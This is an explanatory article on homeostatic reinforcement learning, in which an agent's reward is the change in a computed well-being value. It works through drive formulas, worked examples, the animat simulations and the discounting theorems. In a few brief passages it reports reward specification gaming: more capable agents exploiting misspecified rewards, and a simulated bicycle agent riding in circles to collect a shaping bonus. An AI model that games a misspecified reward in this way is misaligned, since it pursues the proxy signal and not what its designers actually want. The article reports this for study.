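# Reward as the change in an agent's well-being: how the choice shapes what reinforcement learning agents learn

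## What it means to reward a change in well-being

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Designers usually tie the reward to progress on an outside task, such as points in a video game. They can instead give the program a few internal variables to maintain, such as stores of energy and water, and compute from them a single number for how well off it is. The reward is then the change in that number from one moment to the next. Eating brings a reward because it leaves the program better fed, and growing hungrier brings a penalty. The idea descends from a theory of animal motivation that the psychologist Clark Hull published in 1943. Its best-known modern form is called homeostatic reinforcement learning.

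### An agent, a pool and a berry bush

The *agent* is the program that learns, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) describes their interaction as a cycle in which, at each time step, the agent chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the empty middle cell of a three-cell corridor, with a pool at the west end and a berry bush at the east end. The agent has two *needs*, energy and water, which are internal variables it must regulate. Each has a *set point*, or ideal value, of 10 units. The agent begins with 7 units of energy and 4 of water, and uses one unit of each per step. Drinking at the pool adds 6 units of water, and eating at the bush adds 6 units of energy.

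The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here the agent's cell and its two stores. The agent's *actions* are to step west, step east, stay put, or consume whatever the cell holds. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which the world resets. Episodes last five steps in the corridor and longer in published experiments. For example, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses the simulated puzzle DoorKey, in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An episode there ends at the goal or after 640 steps.

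The agent has to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives on the first step counts in full, and one that arrives on the fourth counts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

A reward function determines which policies are optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. What a trained agent does also depends on the learning algorithm, which has to find a policy from limited experience and may never find an optimal one. Much of the confusion about rewarding changes in well-being comes from treating facts about optimal policies as facts about trained agents, or vice versa.

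### Three rewards over the same five steps

Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the east end of the corridor and defines a *task score* that gives the agent 1 point when it first arrives there and nothing otherwise.

The other two rewards depend on a measure of the agent's well-being. The agent's *drive*, D, is the total amount by which its stores fall short of their set points. It starts 3 short on energy and 6 short on water, so D = 9. The *well-being value*, W, is −D, so it starts at −9 and would be 0 if both stores were at their set points. A *level reward* equals W after each step. A *change reward* equals W after the step minus W before it, or W(t+1) − W(t).

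Now let the agent walk to the pool, drink, walk back past its starting cell to the bush, and eat.

| Step | Action | Energy | Water | Task score | Level reward | Change reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 7 | 4 | none | none (W = −9) | none |
| 1 | Step west to the pool | 6 | 3 | 0 | −11 | −2 |
| 2 | Drink | 5 | 8 | 0 | −7 | +4 |
| 3 | Step east | 4 | 7 | 0 | −9 | −2 |
| 4 | Step east to the bush | 3 | 6 | 1 | −11 | −2 |
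| 5 | Eat | 8 | 5 | 0 | −7 | +4 |

On step 4 the agent earns its only point for the task, and it is hungrier and thirstier than it was one step earlier. On step 2 it drinks, and its total shortfall drops from 11 to 7. The change reward measures that drop, so it is +4. The agent is still well short of energy, which keeps the level reward negative because that reward depends on the remaining shortfall.

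The table also shows why an agent has to learn about returns and not just the next reward. At the start, every available action uses up one unit of each store and earns a change reward of −2, so walking west is worthwhile only because of the drink that follows. Under the task score, the sensible route is to go straight east and collect the point on step 1, because with γ = 0.9 the detour to the pool cuts the value of that point by more than a quarter.

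Researchers have used all three. Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning the Selection of Actions for an Autonomous Social Robot*, gave a change reward to Maggie, a wheeled robot at Carlos III University of Madrid. The reward for an action was the robot's well-being after it minus its well-being before. An earlier robot controller by Gadanho, which they name as an inspiration, used a level reward, the well-being value itself. Metoyer added a change reward to a task score. In DoorKey the score was 1 minus a time penalty, so an agent that reached the goal halfway through the time limit earned 0.55. The agent also earned reward for relieving three needs, which were built-up appetites for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors.

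### "Happiness" as the name of a number

*The Ecosystem Path to AGI* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest version of the change reward. Its simulator, Ecotwin, contains animals that learn while they graze, hunt and breed. Each animal has a "happiness network", a function that turns sensor readings such as energy, water, oxygen and smells into one number. The reward at time t is happiness(t) − happiness(t−1). A simulated deer's happiness depends on its energy and the smell of wolves, and a simulated wolf's on its energy and the smell of deer.

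"Well-being" is the label for a function's output and does not imply that the agent feels anything. The simulation would run identically under a different label.

Other authors use "happiness" for different quantities, which makes the literature easy to misread. Strannegård and colleagues use it for the well-being value, whose change is the reward. According to the survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), Salichs and Malfaz use "happy" and "unhappy" for the positive or negative change itself, and Cos and colleagues call that change "hedonic value". *Happiness as an intrinsic motivator in reinforcement learning* (2016) uses "happiness" for running estimates of well-being, some momentary and some longer-term. Daswani and Leike use it for a prediction error, roughly how much better things have turned out than the agent expected. They distinguish happiness from reward,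 which in their account corresponds to pleasure, and they explicitly set aside whether anyone experiences either. When the agent drinks on step 2 of the corridor, for example, its well-being value is −7 and the change is +4. If the agent already knows the corridor perfectly, its happiness in Daswani and Leike's sense is zero, because it expected the drink.

### From homeostasis to a reward function

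Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds. Physiologists have long modelled it as negative feedback. The body senses a gap between a variable's current value and its set point and responds by closing it, much as a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room.

In Hull's drive-reduction theory of motivation, a departure from the set point produces a drive, an urge to act, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. A food pellet rewards a hungry rat because the rat's body is short of food. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it could not explain several observations. Animals eat and drink before any measurable depletion, when there is no drive to reduce. People work for money, which reduces no bodily drive. Rats quickly learn to run down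 an alley for milk they can drink, but even after several trials they show no such eagerness when the milk goes straight into the stomach, although this also relieves their hunger.

Negative-feedback models can produce the command "go and eat", but they do not explain how an animal turns it into a sequence of actions in a world it has to learn about. Reinforcement learning explains this, and neuroscientists widely adopted it as a model of how animals choose, but it takes the reward as given. The Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call the resulting difficulty the "reward paradox". A program that plays Ms. Pac-Man receives its points through a dedicated channel, but an animal in a forest has no such channel. The taste of an apple reaches it as a sensation like any other, and it has to work out for itself what the apple is worth.

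So where does reward come from, if no designer supplies it? The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin took up this question in 2011. Their answer, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, was to turn Hull's idea into a formula. Treat the needs as coordinates in a space, so that the animal's condition is a point H and the ideal condition another point. Let the drive D(H) be a distance between the two. The reward for an outcome is then

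r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}),

the drive before minus the drive after. Since W = −D, this is exactly the change reward. The drink on step 2 of the corridor earns 11 − 7 = 4.

The same meal therefore brings more reward to a hungry animal than to a sated one (given a suitable formula for the distance), and for an animal already at its set point, eating more brings a penalty, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. So the agent has to take its own condition into account when it chooses. Keramati and Gutkin suggest defining the state as the combination of the internal and the external situation, but they acknowledge that this multiplies the number of states until learning becomes, in practice, nearly impossible without some way to generalise across them. Even the corridor goes from 3 states to 363 if each store can hold any whole number of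 units from 0 to 10.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proves that, as long as the agent discounts the future, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set point are the same objective. It also replies to Hull's critics.

In an experiment on anticipation, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without the ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents with the drive-reduction reward could choose at the cue between a warming response and doing nothing. They also learned to warm themselves early, because this made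 the later deviation in temperature smaller. This reward can also explain why agents value money. Reinforcement learning algorithms pass value back from an outcome to whatever reliably predicts it, so a light that signals food, or a coin that buys it, gains value.

The reply about the milk is less satisfying because it adds an assumption that does not follow from the theory. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain computes the reward before digestion, from an estimate of what the food will do based on its taste and feel in the mouth. Milk that bypasses the mouth has no taste, so the estimate and the reward are both zero. This fits the results in rats and also explains how food can be rewarding the moment an animal tastes it. But the animal is now rewarded for a *predicted* reduction in drive, and as they acknowledge, seeking reward matches staying healthy only while the prediction is unbiased.

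### What a designer still has to write down

An animal's body supplies its reward, but something had to determine the set points and the shape of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin attribute these to evolution. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues build a framework on the same idea, defining a good built-in reward function as one that leads to evolutionary success across many environments.

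Evolution shapes what contributes to an animal's well-being, but a person usually decides this for a machine. The happiness networks in Ecotwin change only through evolution, never through learning, yet Strannegård and colleagues note that writing them by hand is often convenient. In the robot Maggie, one need was energy, which followed the battery level, and a robot with a flat battery stops working. Another was boredom, a counter that rose steadily until the robot danced to music. Maggie's designers chose to give it this need, although its hardware could run without dancing.

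This matters because the reward a designer writes down can differ from what the designer wants, which researchers call the *reward specification problem*. In the corridor example, an agent that walks straight to the east end gets a full task score, but if it then stays there, its water runs out on the fourth step. The designer may have wanted the agent to arrive and keep functioning, but the score rewards only arrival. Arrival is a *proxy signal*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and an agent that learns well will pursue the stand-in. In work that Metoyer reviews, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited misspecified rewards more, sometimes with abrupt jumps in behaviour.

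An internal signal looks attractive partly because it requires less hand design than a task score. To train a self-driving car with a task score, someone has to assign numbers to arriving quickly, obeying each traffic law and everything else that matters. Juechems and Summerfield note that such hand design is laborious and does not scale to real-world settings. With needs, the designer lists a few variables and leaves the agent to discover what satisfies them. Castro-González and colleagues gave the robot Maggie no specific goals and no model of what its actions would do. All its estimates started out equal, but after a six-hour learning session it had learned to value dancing when it wanted entertainment and music was playing. It had also learned to value switching the music on, although this did not directly relieve its boredom. An agent's priorities can also shift without further instruction.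 The corridor agent, for example, has more reason to visit the pool when it is thirsty and the bush when it is hungry. Because a need can be fully satisfied, some researchers also hope that such a reward is safer to maximise than a score with no upper limit.

Still, W is also a proxy for the agent's being in good order, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer chose the needs, their set points and the rule for combining them into one number. One problem with adding up the shortfalls, as in the corridor, is that it gives the same well-being, −10, to an agent with full energy and no water as to one with both stores half full.

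## How needs are combined into one well-being value

Squaring the shortfalls before adding them distinguishes the agent that has no water from the one with both stores half full. An empty 10-unit store then adds 100 to the total, while two half-empty stores add 25 each, or 50 together.

Keramati and Gutkin use a general version of this idea, with two parameters:

D = (Σ |h* − h|^n)^(1/m)

The formula raises the distance between each need's value h and its set point h* to the power n, adds the results over all needs, and takes the m-th root of the total. With n = m = 1 this is the plain sum from the corridor, with n = m = 2 it is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and with n = 2 and m = 1 it is the sum of squares. Yoshida and colleagues swap the letters, using m for the power and n for the root, so the condition "n > m > 1" in the 2014 paper becomes "m > n > 1" in their review.

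Keramati and Gutkin treat n and m, which nobody has measured in an animal, as free parameters. They ask what values would reproduce four facts about motivation: larger portions are worth more, hunger makes a portion worth more, another pressing need makes it worth less, and animals avoid risk. They find that reproducing all four requires n > m > 1. The derivation shows which facts depend on n > m and which depend on m > 1.

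### Why a meal pays what it does

Let x be the shortfall in the need that a meal serves, k the size of the meal, and R the total that all the other needs contribute inside the root. The drive before the meal is

D(x) = (x^n + R)^(1/m),

and the meal pays D(x) − D(x − k). As long as the meal does not overshoot the set point, a larger k leaves a smaller drive behind, so larger doses pay more. Any positive n and m give this result.

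The effect of deprivation depends on the slope of the drive, which is

D′(x) = (n/m) · x^(n−1) · (x^n + R)^(1/m − 1).

If the slope steepens as x grows, the same meal pays more to a hungrier agent. For each small percentage increase in x, the slope increases by that percentage times

(n − 1) − n(1 − 1/m) · x^n / (x^n + R).

The fraction at the end lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when all other needs are met, which reduces the whole expression to n/m − 1. If m > 1, any other unmet need makes the expression larger, so deprivation always increases the reward when n > m.

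The same steepening produces risk aversion. The first units of a meal bring more reward than the last ones, so an agent prefers a guaranteed medium-sized meal to a gamble between a large meal and nothing when both options give the same amount of food on average.

An unrelated need lowers the pay for a different reason. When R increases, the reward changes in proportion to

(x^n + R)^(1/m − 1) − ((x − k)^n + R)^(1/m − 1).

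When m > 1, the exponent is negative, so the larger total gives the smaller number and the difference is negative. When m = 1, the exponent is zero and the difference disappears, so competition between needs comes entirely from the root.

These results hold below the set point. The formula treats an excess like a shortage of the same size, which is a strong assumption. Keramati and Gutkin mention that an organism cannot recover once its body temperature passes 45 °C, about 8 degrees above normal for a human, but people do recover from cooling by the same amount.

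### The same meal with and without a second need

With n = 4 and m = 3, an agent whose only need is 8 units short has a drive of 8^(4/3) = 16. A meal of 7 units cuts both the shortfall and the drive to 1, so the reward is 15. If the agent had started 27 units short, the same meal would have given a reward of 26.7.

The same function makes the agent risk-averse. From a shortfall of 8, a certain meal of 4 units gives a reward of 9.65, while a coin toss between 8 units and nothing gives 16 or 0, an average of 8. Losses also weigh more than gains, a property that Yoshida and colleagues connect with prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. From the same starting point, losing 4 units gives a reward of −11.5, which is larger in size than the 9.65 for gaining 4.

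If the agent also has a second need that is 27 units short, that need alone would give a drive of 27^(4/3) = 81. With both needs, the drive is 81.21 before the 7-unit meal and 81.00 after it, so the same meal now gives a reward of about 0.21 instead of 15.

Other ways of combining the needs treat this meal very differently.

| Drive | 8 → 1, only need | 8 → 1, second need 27 short | 27 → 20, only need |
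|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of shortfalls (n = 1, m = 1) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of squares (n = 2, m = 1) | 63 | 63 | 329 |
| Euclidean distance (n = 2, m = 2) | 7 | 1.1 | 7 |
| n = 4, m = 3 | 15 | 0.21 | 26.7 |
| Largest shortfall only | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Under the sum of squares, the reward for each unit of a need met grows with that need's shortfall, but the needs do not interact. However thirsty the agent is, reducing the shortfall in some other need from 8 to 1 gives a reward of 63. Under Euclidean distance, a larger shortfall in one need reduces the reward for meeting another, but when only one need is unmet, each unit earns the same reward whatever the size of the shortfall. The largest-shortfall rule, which the formula approaches as n and m grow together, gives no reward for meeting any need except the worst one.

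An agent does not need the root to attend to its most urgent need. Taking a root never changes which of two totals is larger, so at any given moment the ranking of outcomes that are certain depends only on the sum inside. An agent that is 8 units short of food and 27 short of water, and has to choose between 7 units of either, should drink first with or without the root. Under the sum of squares, its reward is 329 for water and 63 for food. With n = 4 and m = 3, it is 26.5 for water and 0.21 for food.

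The root matters when the agent has to compare rewards that differ in timing or probability, or compare them with a reward from another source. If the designer adds a task score, as Metoyer did, one task point is worth less than the meal that gives a reward of 15 and nearly five times as much as the meal that gives 0.21. The low reward is temporary, because the same meal gives 15 again once the agent has drunk its fill. But an agent that first finds food while parched receives 0.21 among rewards a hundred times larger, and it can easily fail to learn that the food has any value.

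Animal experiments support the directions of these effects but provide little evidence of their sizes. Keramati and Gutkin note that in experiments where each further reward costs more responses than the last, rats persist longer for bigger rewards and when they are hungrier. Calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that could move between two compartments, one riskier than the other, which supplied the same average energy, just enough to cover what the agent used. The agent learned to prefer the safer compartment. Any n > m > 1 would fit all these results, so they give no reason to prefer n = 4 with m = 3.

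Keramati and Gutkin offer an interpretation of the drive as the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given condition, so rare conditions have a high drive. This interpretation does not obviously favour competition between needs. If the needs vary independently, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, so the drive is additive and the needs do not interact.

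### Weights and units

The formula has no explicit weights, but it always weights the needs implicitly. If the designer records water in millilitres and energy in kilojoules, those units determine how much one counts against the other. Set points can also weight the needs. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) simulate an agent with two resources whose set points are 1 and 2. When both stores are empty, the second is twice as far from its set point as the first.

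The older approach gives each need an explicit weight. Konidaris and Barto rewarded an agent with a weighted sum of satisfaction levels, each ranging from 0 (total dissatisfaction) to 1 (satiation). The weights were priorities that changed over time and favoured resources that were hard to reach. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, leave out such priorities, arguing that an agent that explores will discover how much of each resource is available and plan accordingly.

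For scarcity this is a good argument. If water is far away, an agent that maximises its return already has a reason to set out early, and a designer who also raises the weight on water counts the distance twice. But exploration cannot replace a weight that expresses how much a need matters. If an agent has needs for energy and novelty, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then without weights the formula does not make an empty battery any worse than boredom.

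### Needs that fall by themselves

In the corridor, both stores fall by one unit per step whatever the agent does. Laurencon and colleagues criticise earlier homeostatic models for leaving out this decline. If the internal state changes only when the agent acts, the agent needs to reach its set point only once and can then stay idle forever.

They also object to counting time in actions. When every action takes one step, the discount factor represents a preference for doing one thing before another, regardless of how long each takes. A sip of water and an hour's walk then get the same discount.

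Their model runs in continuous time. The needs drift on their own, and actions push them up or down. The reward becomes a rate, the speed at which the drive is falling at each moment:

r(t) = −dD/dt

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Laurencon and colleagues use the Euclidean drive, which here is 5. If both shortfalls grow by 1 unit per hour while the agent rests, it receives reward at a rate of −(3 × 1 + 4 × 1)/5 = −1.4 per hour, so it is now penalized for doing nothing. If it eats, so that its food shortfall shrinks by 4 units per hour while its water shortfall still grows by 1, the rate is (3 × 4 − 4 × 1)/5 = +1.6 per hour. Laurencon and colleagues prove that seeking reward and staying close to the set point are still equivalent in continuous time.

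Their simulated agent lives in a closed two-dimensional room with resources at fixed places. It can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. As its muscles tire, it loses the ability to run and then to walk, and past a certain level of sleepiness it can only sleep. The agent starts with its drive function but without a model of how its body or the room works. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's state will change, and another learns to estimate the total discounted drive expected from any position and condition.

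After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped the second network's estimates of expected drive across the room for agents that lacked only one resource. Expected drive was lower near that resource, so the agent had learned where to find what it needed, though the reward did not specify the locations. The main results do not compare this reward with a different one, so the experiment does not show that the agent learned better with it.

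Once needs have their own dynamics, they can interact through the body as well as through the drive formula. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, an infection disturbs the immune system and a fever helps to restore it. An agent that looks only one step ahead would resist the fever because it raises temperature above its set point, while an agent that minimises the drive over a longer period accepts it. No choice of n and m produces this behaviour by itself, and it would appear even with a purely additive drive.

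### What the agent has to observe

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. A reward for changes in need meets this condition only if the needs are part of the state. In the corridor, eating at the bush with 3 units of energy and 6 of water gives a reward of +4. Eating there with both stores full gives −1, because the agent is not short of energy and uses a unit of water. An agent that observes only its cell would receive +4 on one visit and −1 on another for the same action in the same cell, so at best it could learn an average.

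Laurencon and colleagues give their agent the distance of each need from its set point, much as a person can feel hungry without knowing their blood glucose level or its ideal value. These distances are enough to determine the drive, which depends on nothing else, provided that the sensors measure them correctly.

Research at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg supports giving agents this information. *Exploration strategies for homeostatic agents* (2019) tested two exploration methods for artificial animals that took into account how far their needs were from acceptable levels. The animals received reward for steps towards the ideal and punishment for steps away from it. Across a range of environments, they outperformed common reinforcement learning methods that ignored internal variables.

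### Artificial animals in Gothenburg

The Chalmers researcher Claes Strannegård and several co-workers and students have tried more than one approach to combining the needs of artificial animals, which they call *animats*. In *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals* (Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues, 2018), each need keeps its own reward. The reward is the change in the need's level, x(t+1) − x(t), where x is between 0 and 1. They prefer this to merging the rewards because no amount of water can make up for a lack of energy, and running out of either may kill the animal.

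The animat learns a separate set of values for each need, estimating an action's effect on energy independently of its effect on water. It combines these estimates only when choosing an action. For each action, it adds the change it expects in each need to that need's current level, then picks the action whose lowest resulting level is highest.

Suppose energy is at 0.6 and water at 0.8. Eating should add 0.1 to energy and take 0.05 from water, which would leave the lower of the two levels at 0.7. Drinking should add 0.1 to water and take 0.05 from energy, which would leave the lower level at 0.55, so the animat eats.

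This resembles the largest-shortfall rule in the table, whose worst feature is that an agent rewarded only for changes in its lowest need would learn nothing from a meal eaten while thirsty. The animat avoids this by recording how the meal changed its energy, and it can use that knowledge later.

In one test, a simulated sheep lived on a strip of three blocks, with grass, sand and water. Eating grass added 0.1 to its energy, and drinking added 0.1 to its water. Most attempts to eat or drink in the wrong place lowered both by 0.05. By the twentieth time step its memory had settled, and it survived by alternating between grass and water according to which need was lower. A sheep that acted at random soon died, but that is a weak baseline, and the test does not show whether choosing by the lowest need works better than choosing by a sum.

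The later simulator Ecotwin went back to a single happiness value. Strannegård and colleagues used it to model copepods, tiny crustaceans whose happiness depended on their energy and on light intensity. After a million steps of training, the copepods rose towards the surface to graze at night and sank into darker water by day, as real copepods do. Nobody programmed this daily migration, which Strannegård and colleagues present as emergent, but the designers had supplied one of the two things the copepods were trading off by making light an input to the happiness function.

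Karlsson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Three-Species Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, a master's thesis that Strannegård supervised, gives the formula for a happiness function of this kind. Each need has a level h between 0 (empty) and 1 (ideal), and contributes

ln(1 + λh) / ln(1 + λ).

This *utility function* also runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how sharply it bends. With λ = 10, which Karlsson used for energy, going from empty to one-tenth full adds 0.29 to happiness, while the last tenth adds only 0.04. So an animal gets the most reward from a meal when it is close to starving.

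Smells also affect happiness. The smell of food raises it by up to 0.01, with a larger effect when the animal is hungry, and the smell of a predator lowers it by up to 0.01 regardless of hunger. The reward is the change in happiness, minus 5 if the animal dies. The animals can observe their own energy, along with what they see and smell.

Under this function, larger doses give more reward, deprivation increases the reward, and the animal avoids risk, all because the logarithm flattens as a need fills up. But the function adds the contributions of different needs, so a severe need does not reduce the reward for meeting another one. In some of the environments Karlsson tried, the happiness function worked better than a simple reward for eating with a penalty for dying. This result provides little evidence about how to combine needs, though, because energy was the only need the deer and wolves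 had.

In *A Generic Model of Motivation in Artificial Animals Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a student thesis from the same project, Kleve and Ferrari (2022) also build happiness by combining simple utility functions, one for each need, so a designer can adjust one need without disturbing the others. They add a rule that vital needs take priority over non-vital and sensory ones.

They object that earlier homeostatic rewards don't let a designer control how important each need is or how the needs interact. This is slightly unfair to Keramati and Gutkin, whose root does make needs interact. But n and m apply to every need alike, so raising m strengthens the competition between all needs at once. A designer cannot use it to make thirst suppress curiosity without also letting curiosity suppress thirst.

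Kleve and Ferrari compared their two happiness functions with the earlier homeostatic reward, a generalised version of it, and a baseline that rewarded animats for staying alive. One of their functions performed best in every environment they tested, and animats trained with it learned all six target behaviours. Both functions outperformed the survival baseline. In a more general marine environment, the framework reproduced the copepods' daily migration and their quick escapes from fast-approaching predators.

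They also found that the earlier homeostatic rewards fail in environments where animats eventually die. Keramati and Gutkin's own simulations had been more reassuring. In one, an agent with a single need started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down on each trial. Over a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Setting n = m = 1 changed how the agents spread out, but their deviations were still limited.

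This is because long runs of steps in the same direction are unlikely by chance. An agent usually turns back early, and when it returns to a level, it has already learned that the next step outwards brings a penalty. But that agent could undo any step immediately, its need never drifted, and nothing could kill it. An animat has to find food while its energy runs down, and it may not survive long enough to learn from a mistake. Its reward must also include a value for death, which the drive function alone does not determine.

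## What the rewards add up to over time

How low the value of death must be depends on the future return the agent gives up by dying. That return has a simple form when the reward is the change in well-being.

Write W(0) for the well-being value at the start of an episode and W(T) for the value after its last step. The reward on step t is W(t) − W(t−1). If the agent adds up its rewards without discounting, every value between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For three steps,

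[W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + [W(3) − W(2)] = W(3) − W(0).

This is a telescoping sum, so the undiscounted return is W(T) − W(0), whatever the number of steps. In the corridor, the five change rewards were −2, +4, −2, −2 and +4. They add up to +2, the final value of −7 minus the initial value of −9. Any other five steps from −9 to −7 would have had the same return, even if the agent had come close to dying of thirst on the way.

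### How discounting makes the path matter

With discounting, the reward on step t has the weight γ^(t−1), and the two appearances of W(t) no longer cancel. The value enters with a plus sign on step t, with weight γ^(t−1), and with a minus sign on the next step, with the smaller weight γ^t. The difference between the two weights is (1−γ)γ^(t−1), so the return is

−W(0) + (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) W(t) + γ^(T−1) W(T),

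where the sum runs from t = 1 to t = T−1. The agent cannot influence W(0). Every value along the way now counts in its favour, and early values count more than late ones. The last value keeps its whole weight because no later step subtracts it.

Three paths that start and end at the same value show the effect.

| Well-being value over three steps | Change rewards | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.9 |
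|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 10 → 10 → 5 | +5, 0, −5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 → 5 → 5 → 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 → 0 → 0 → 5 | −5, 0, +5 | 0 | −0.95 |

On the top path, the gain of 5 comes at once and counts in full. The loss of 5 comes two steps later and counts as 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, which leaves a return of 0.95. The bottom path has the same rewards with the signs reversed, so its return is −0.95. The preference for the top path weakens as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the two paths return only about 0.10 and −0.10.

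Keramati and Gutkin compare the drive to height on a hill. A walker has an hour to get from a drop-off point to a pick-up point and wants to keep the total height along the way as low as possible, with near-term height counting most. The best plan is to go down straight away, stay at the bottom as long as possible and climb only at the end. If all moments count equally and the walker adds up only the changes in height, a later descent can offset any climb, so the total depends only on the heights of the two end points.

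They derive a testable prediction from this. Suppose an animal can choose the order of two outcomes, one that brings it closer to its set point and one that takes it further away, and the net effect is the same in either order. It should take the helpful outcome first, as on the top path in the table. An animal that did not discount future rewards would have no preference.

### The equivalence theorem

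The same rearrangement proves Keramati and Gutkin's theorem that seeking reward and staying close to the set point are one objective as long as γ is below 1. For a path that ends at the set point, where the drive is zero, it gives

discounted drive reductions = D(0) − (1−γ) × discounted drives,

where the discounted drives are D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) and so on. D(0) is the same for every path, and 1−γ is positive, so whatever raises the left-hand side must lower the sum of drives on the right. If γ = 1, the factor 1−γ is zero and the sum of drives drops out. Every path that reaches the set point then returns exactly D(0), however long the agent takes and however far it strays.

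The proof only covers paths that reach the set point and stop there. That is a real restriction, because an animal whose stores keep running down never gets to stop. But the result also holds in an endless task, as long as the well-being value stays within some fixed range. As T grows, γ^(T−1) shrinks towards zero and the final value drops out, which leaves

change return = (1−γ) × level return − W(0).

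The level return is W(1) + γW(2) + γ²W(3) and so on. W(0) is already settled when the agent starts to choose, so a policy with a higher level return always has a higher change return. The equation holds for every course that events could take, and therefore also for the average over a world with chance in it. *In an endless task, change and level rewards favour the same policies.*

This holds for the three paths. If each continues at 5 for ever, their level returns are 59.5, 50 and 40.5. Dividing each by ten and subtracting the starting value of 5 gives 0.95, 0 and −0.95, as before.

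The weights (1−γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1 over an endless task, so the change return is the discounted average of the agent's future well-being minus its present well-being. The return can therefore never exceed the gap between the agent's present well-being and the highest possible level, which limits what the agent can gain by gaming the signal. A lower discount factor puts more of the average's weight on the near future. At γ = 0.9 the next ten steps carry 65 per cent of the weight, and at γ = 0.99 just under 10 per cent. Under either reward, an agent with the lower discount factor will accept much more hunger later in exchange for a little comfort now.

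A learning algorithm may still find these policies faster with one reward than with the other.

Keramati and Gutkin also present the theorem as a reason why animals discount the future at all. They argue that without discounting, an animal that seeks reward would have no reason to stay near its set point. This holds only if the animal's reward is a change reward. With a level reward, an animal with a finite life would stay near its set point without discounting, because each step spent hungry would lower its total reward and later meals could not make up the loss. The argument therefore shows that an animal rewarded for reducing its drive must discount to stay near its set point, but not that every animal that stays near its set point must discount.

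They also write that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. This is true of the general point that early deviations hurt more, but not of the exact equivalence. Suppose a reward delayed by t steps counts 1/(1+t) as much as an immediate one. Under a level reward, W(2) then counts half as much as W(1). Under a change reward, W(1) has the weight 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and W(2) has the weight 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so W(2) counts only a third as much. The change reward makes this agent more impatient than the level reward does, and the two can favour different policies. Under exponential discounting, which uses a fixed γ, the differences between successive weights shrink at the same rate as the weights themselves, so the two rewards rank policies the same way.

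### Potential-based shaping

The factor 1−γ also separates the change reward from a similar-looking reward used in *reward shaping*, the practice of adding smaller rewards for progress to help an agent learn when task scores are rare. If these added rewards are badly chosen, they change the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

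Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the task reward on every step. This leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) shows the difference in a toy version of the bicycle problem, in which each step costs 1 point and the goal is worth 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, the rider makes a net gain by going forward and back, and without discounting it can repeat this for ever. With a potential that rises by 3 per step instead, stepping back costs the 3 points that stepping forward earned.

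The proof is again a telescoping sum, but this time the terms cancel exactly, even with discounting. Each step's bonus adds γ times the potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step's bonus, which is discounted by a further factor of γ, subtracts the same amount. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does. Individual steps in a loop can still have a positive bonus, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its total bonus by going round the loop. Since every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, a policy that was nearly optimal without the bonuses remains nearly optimal with them.

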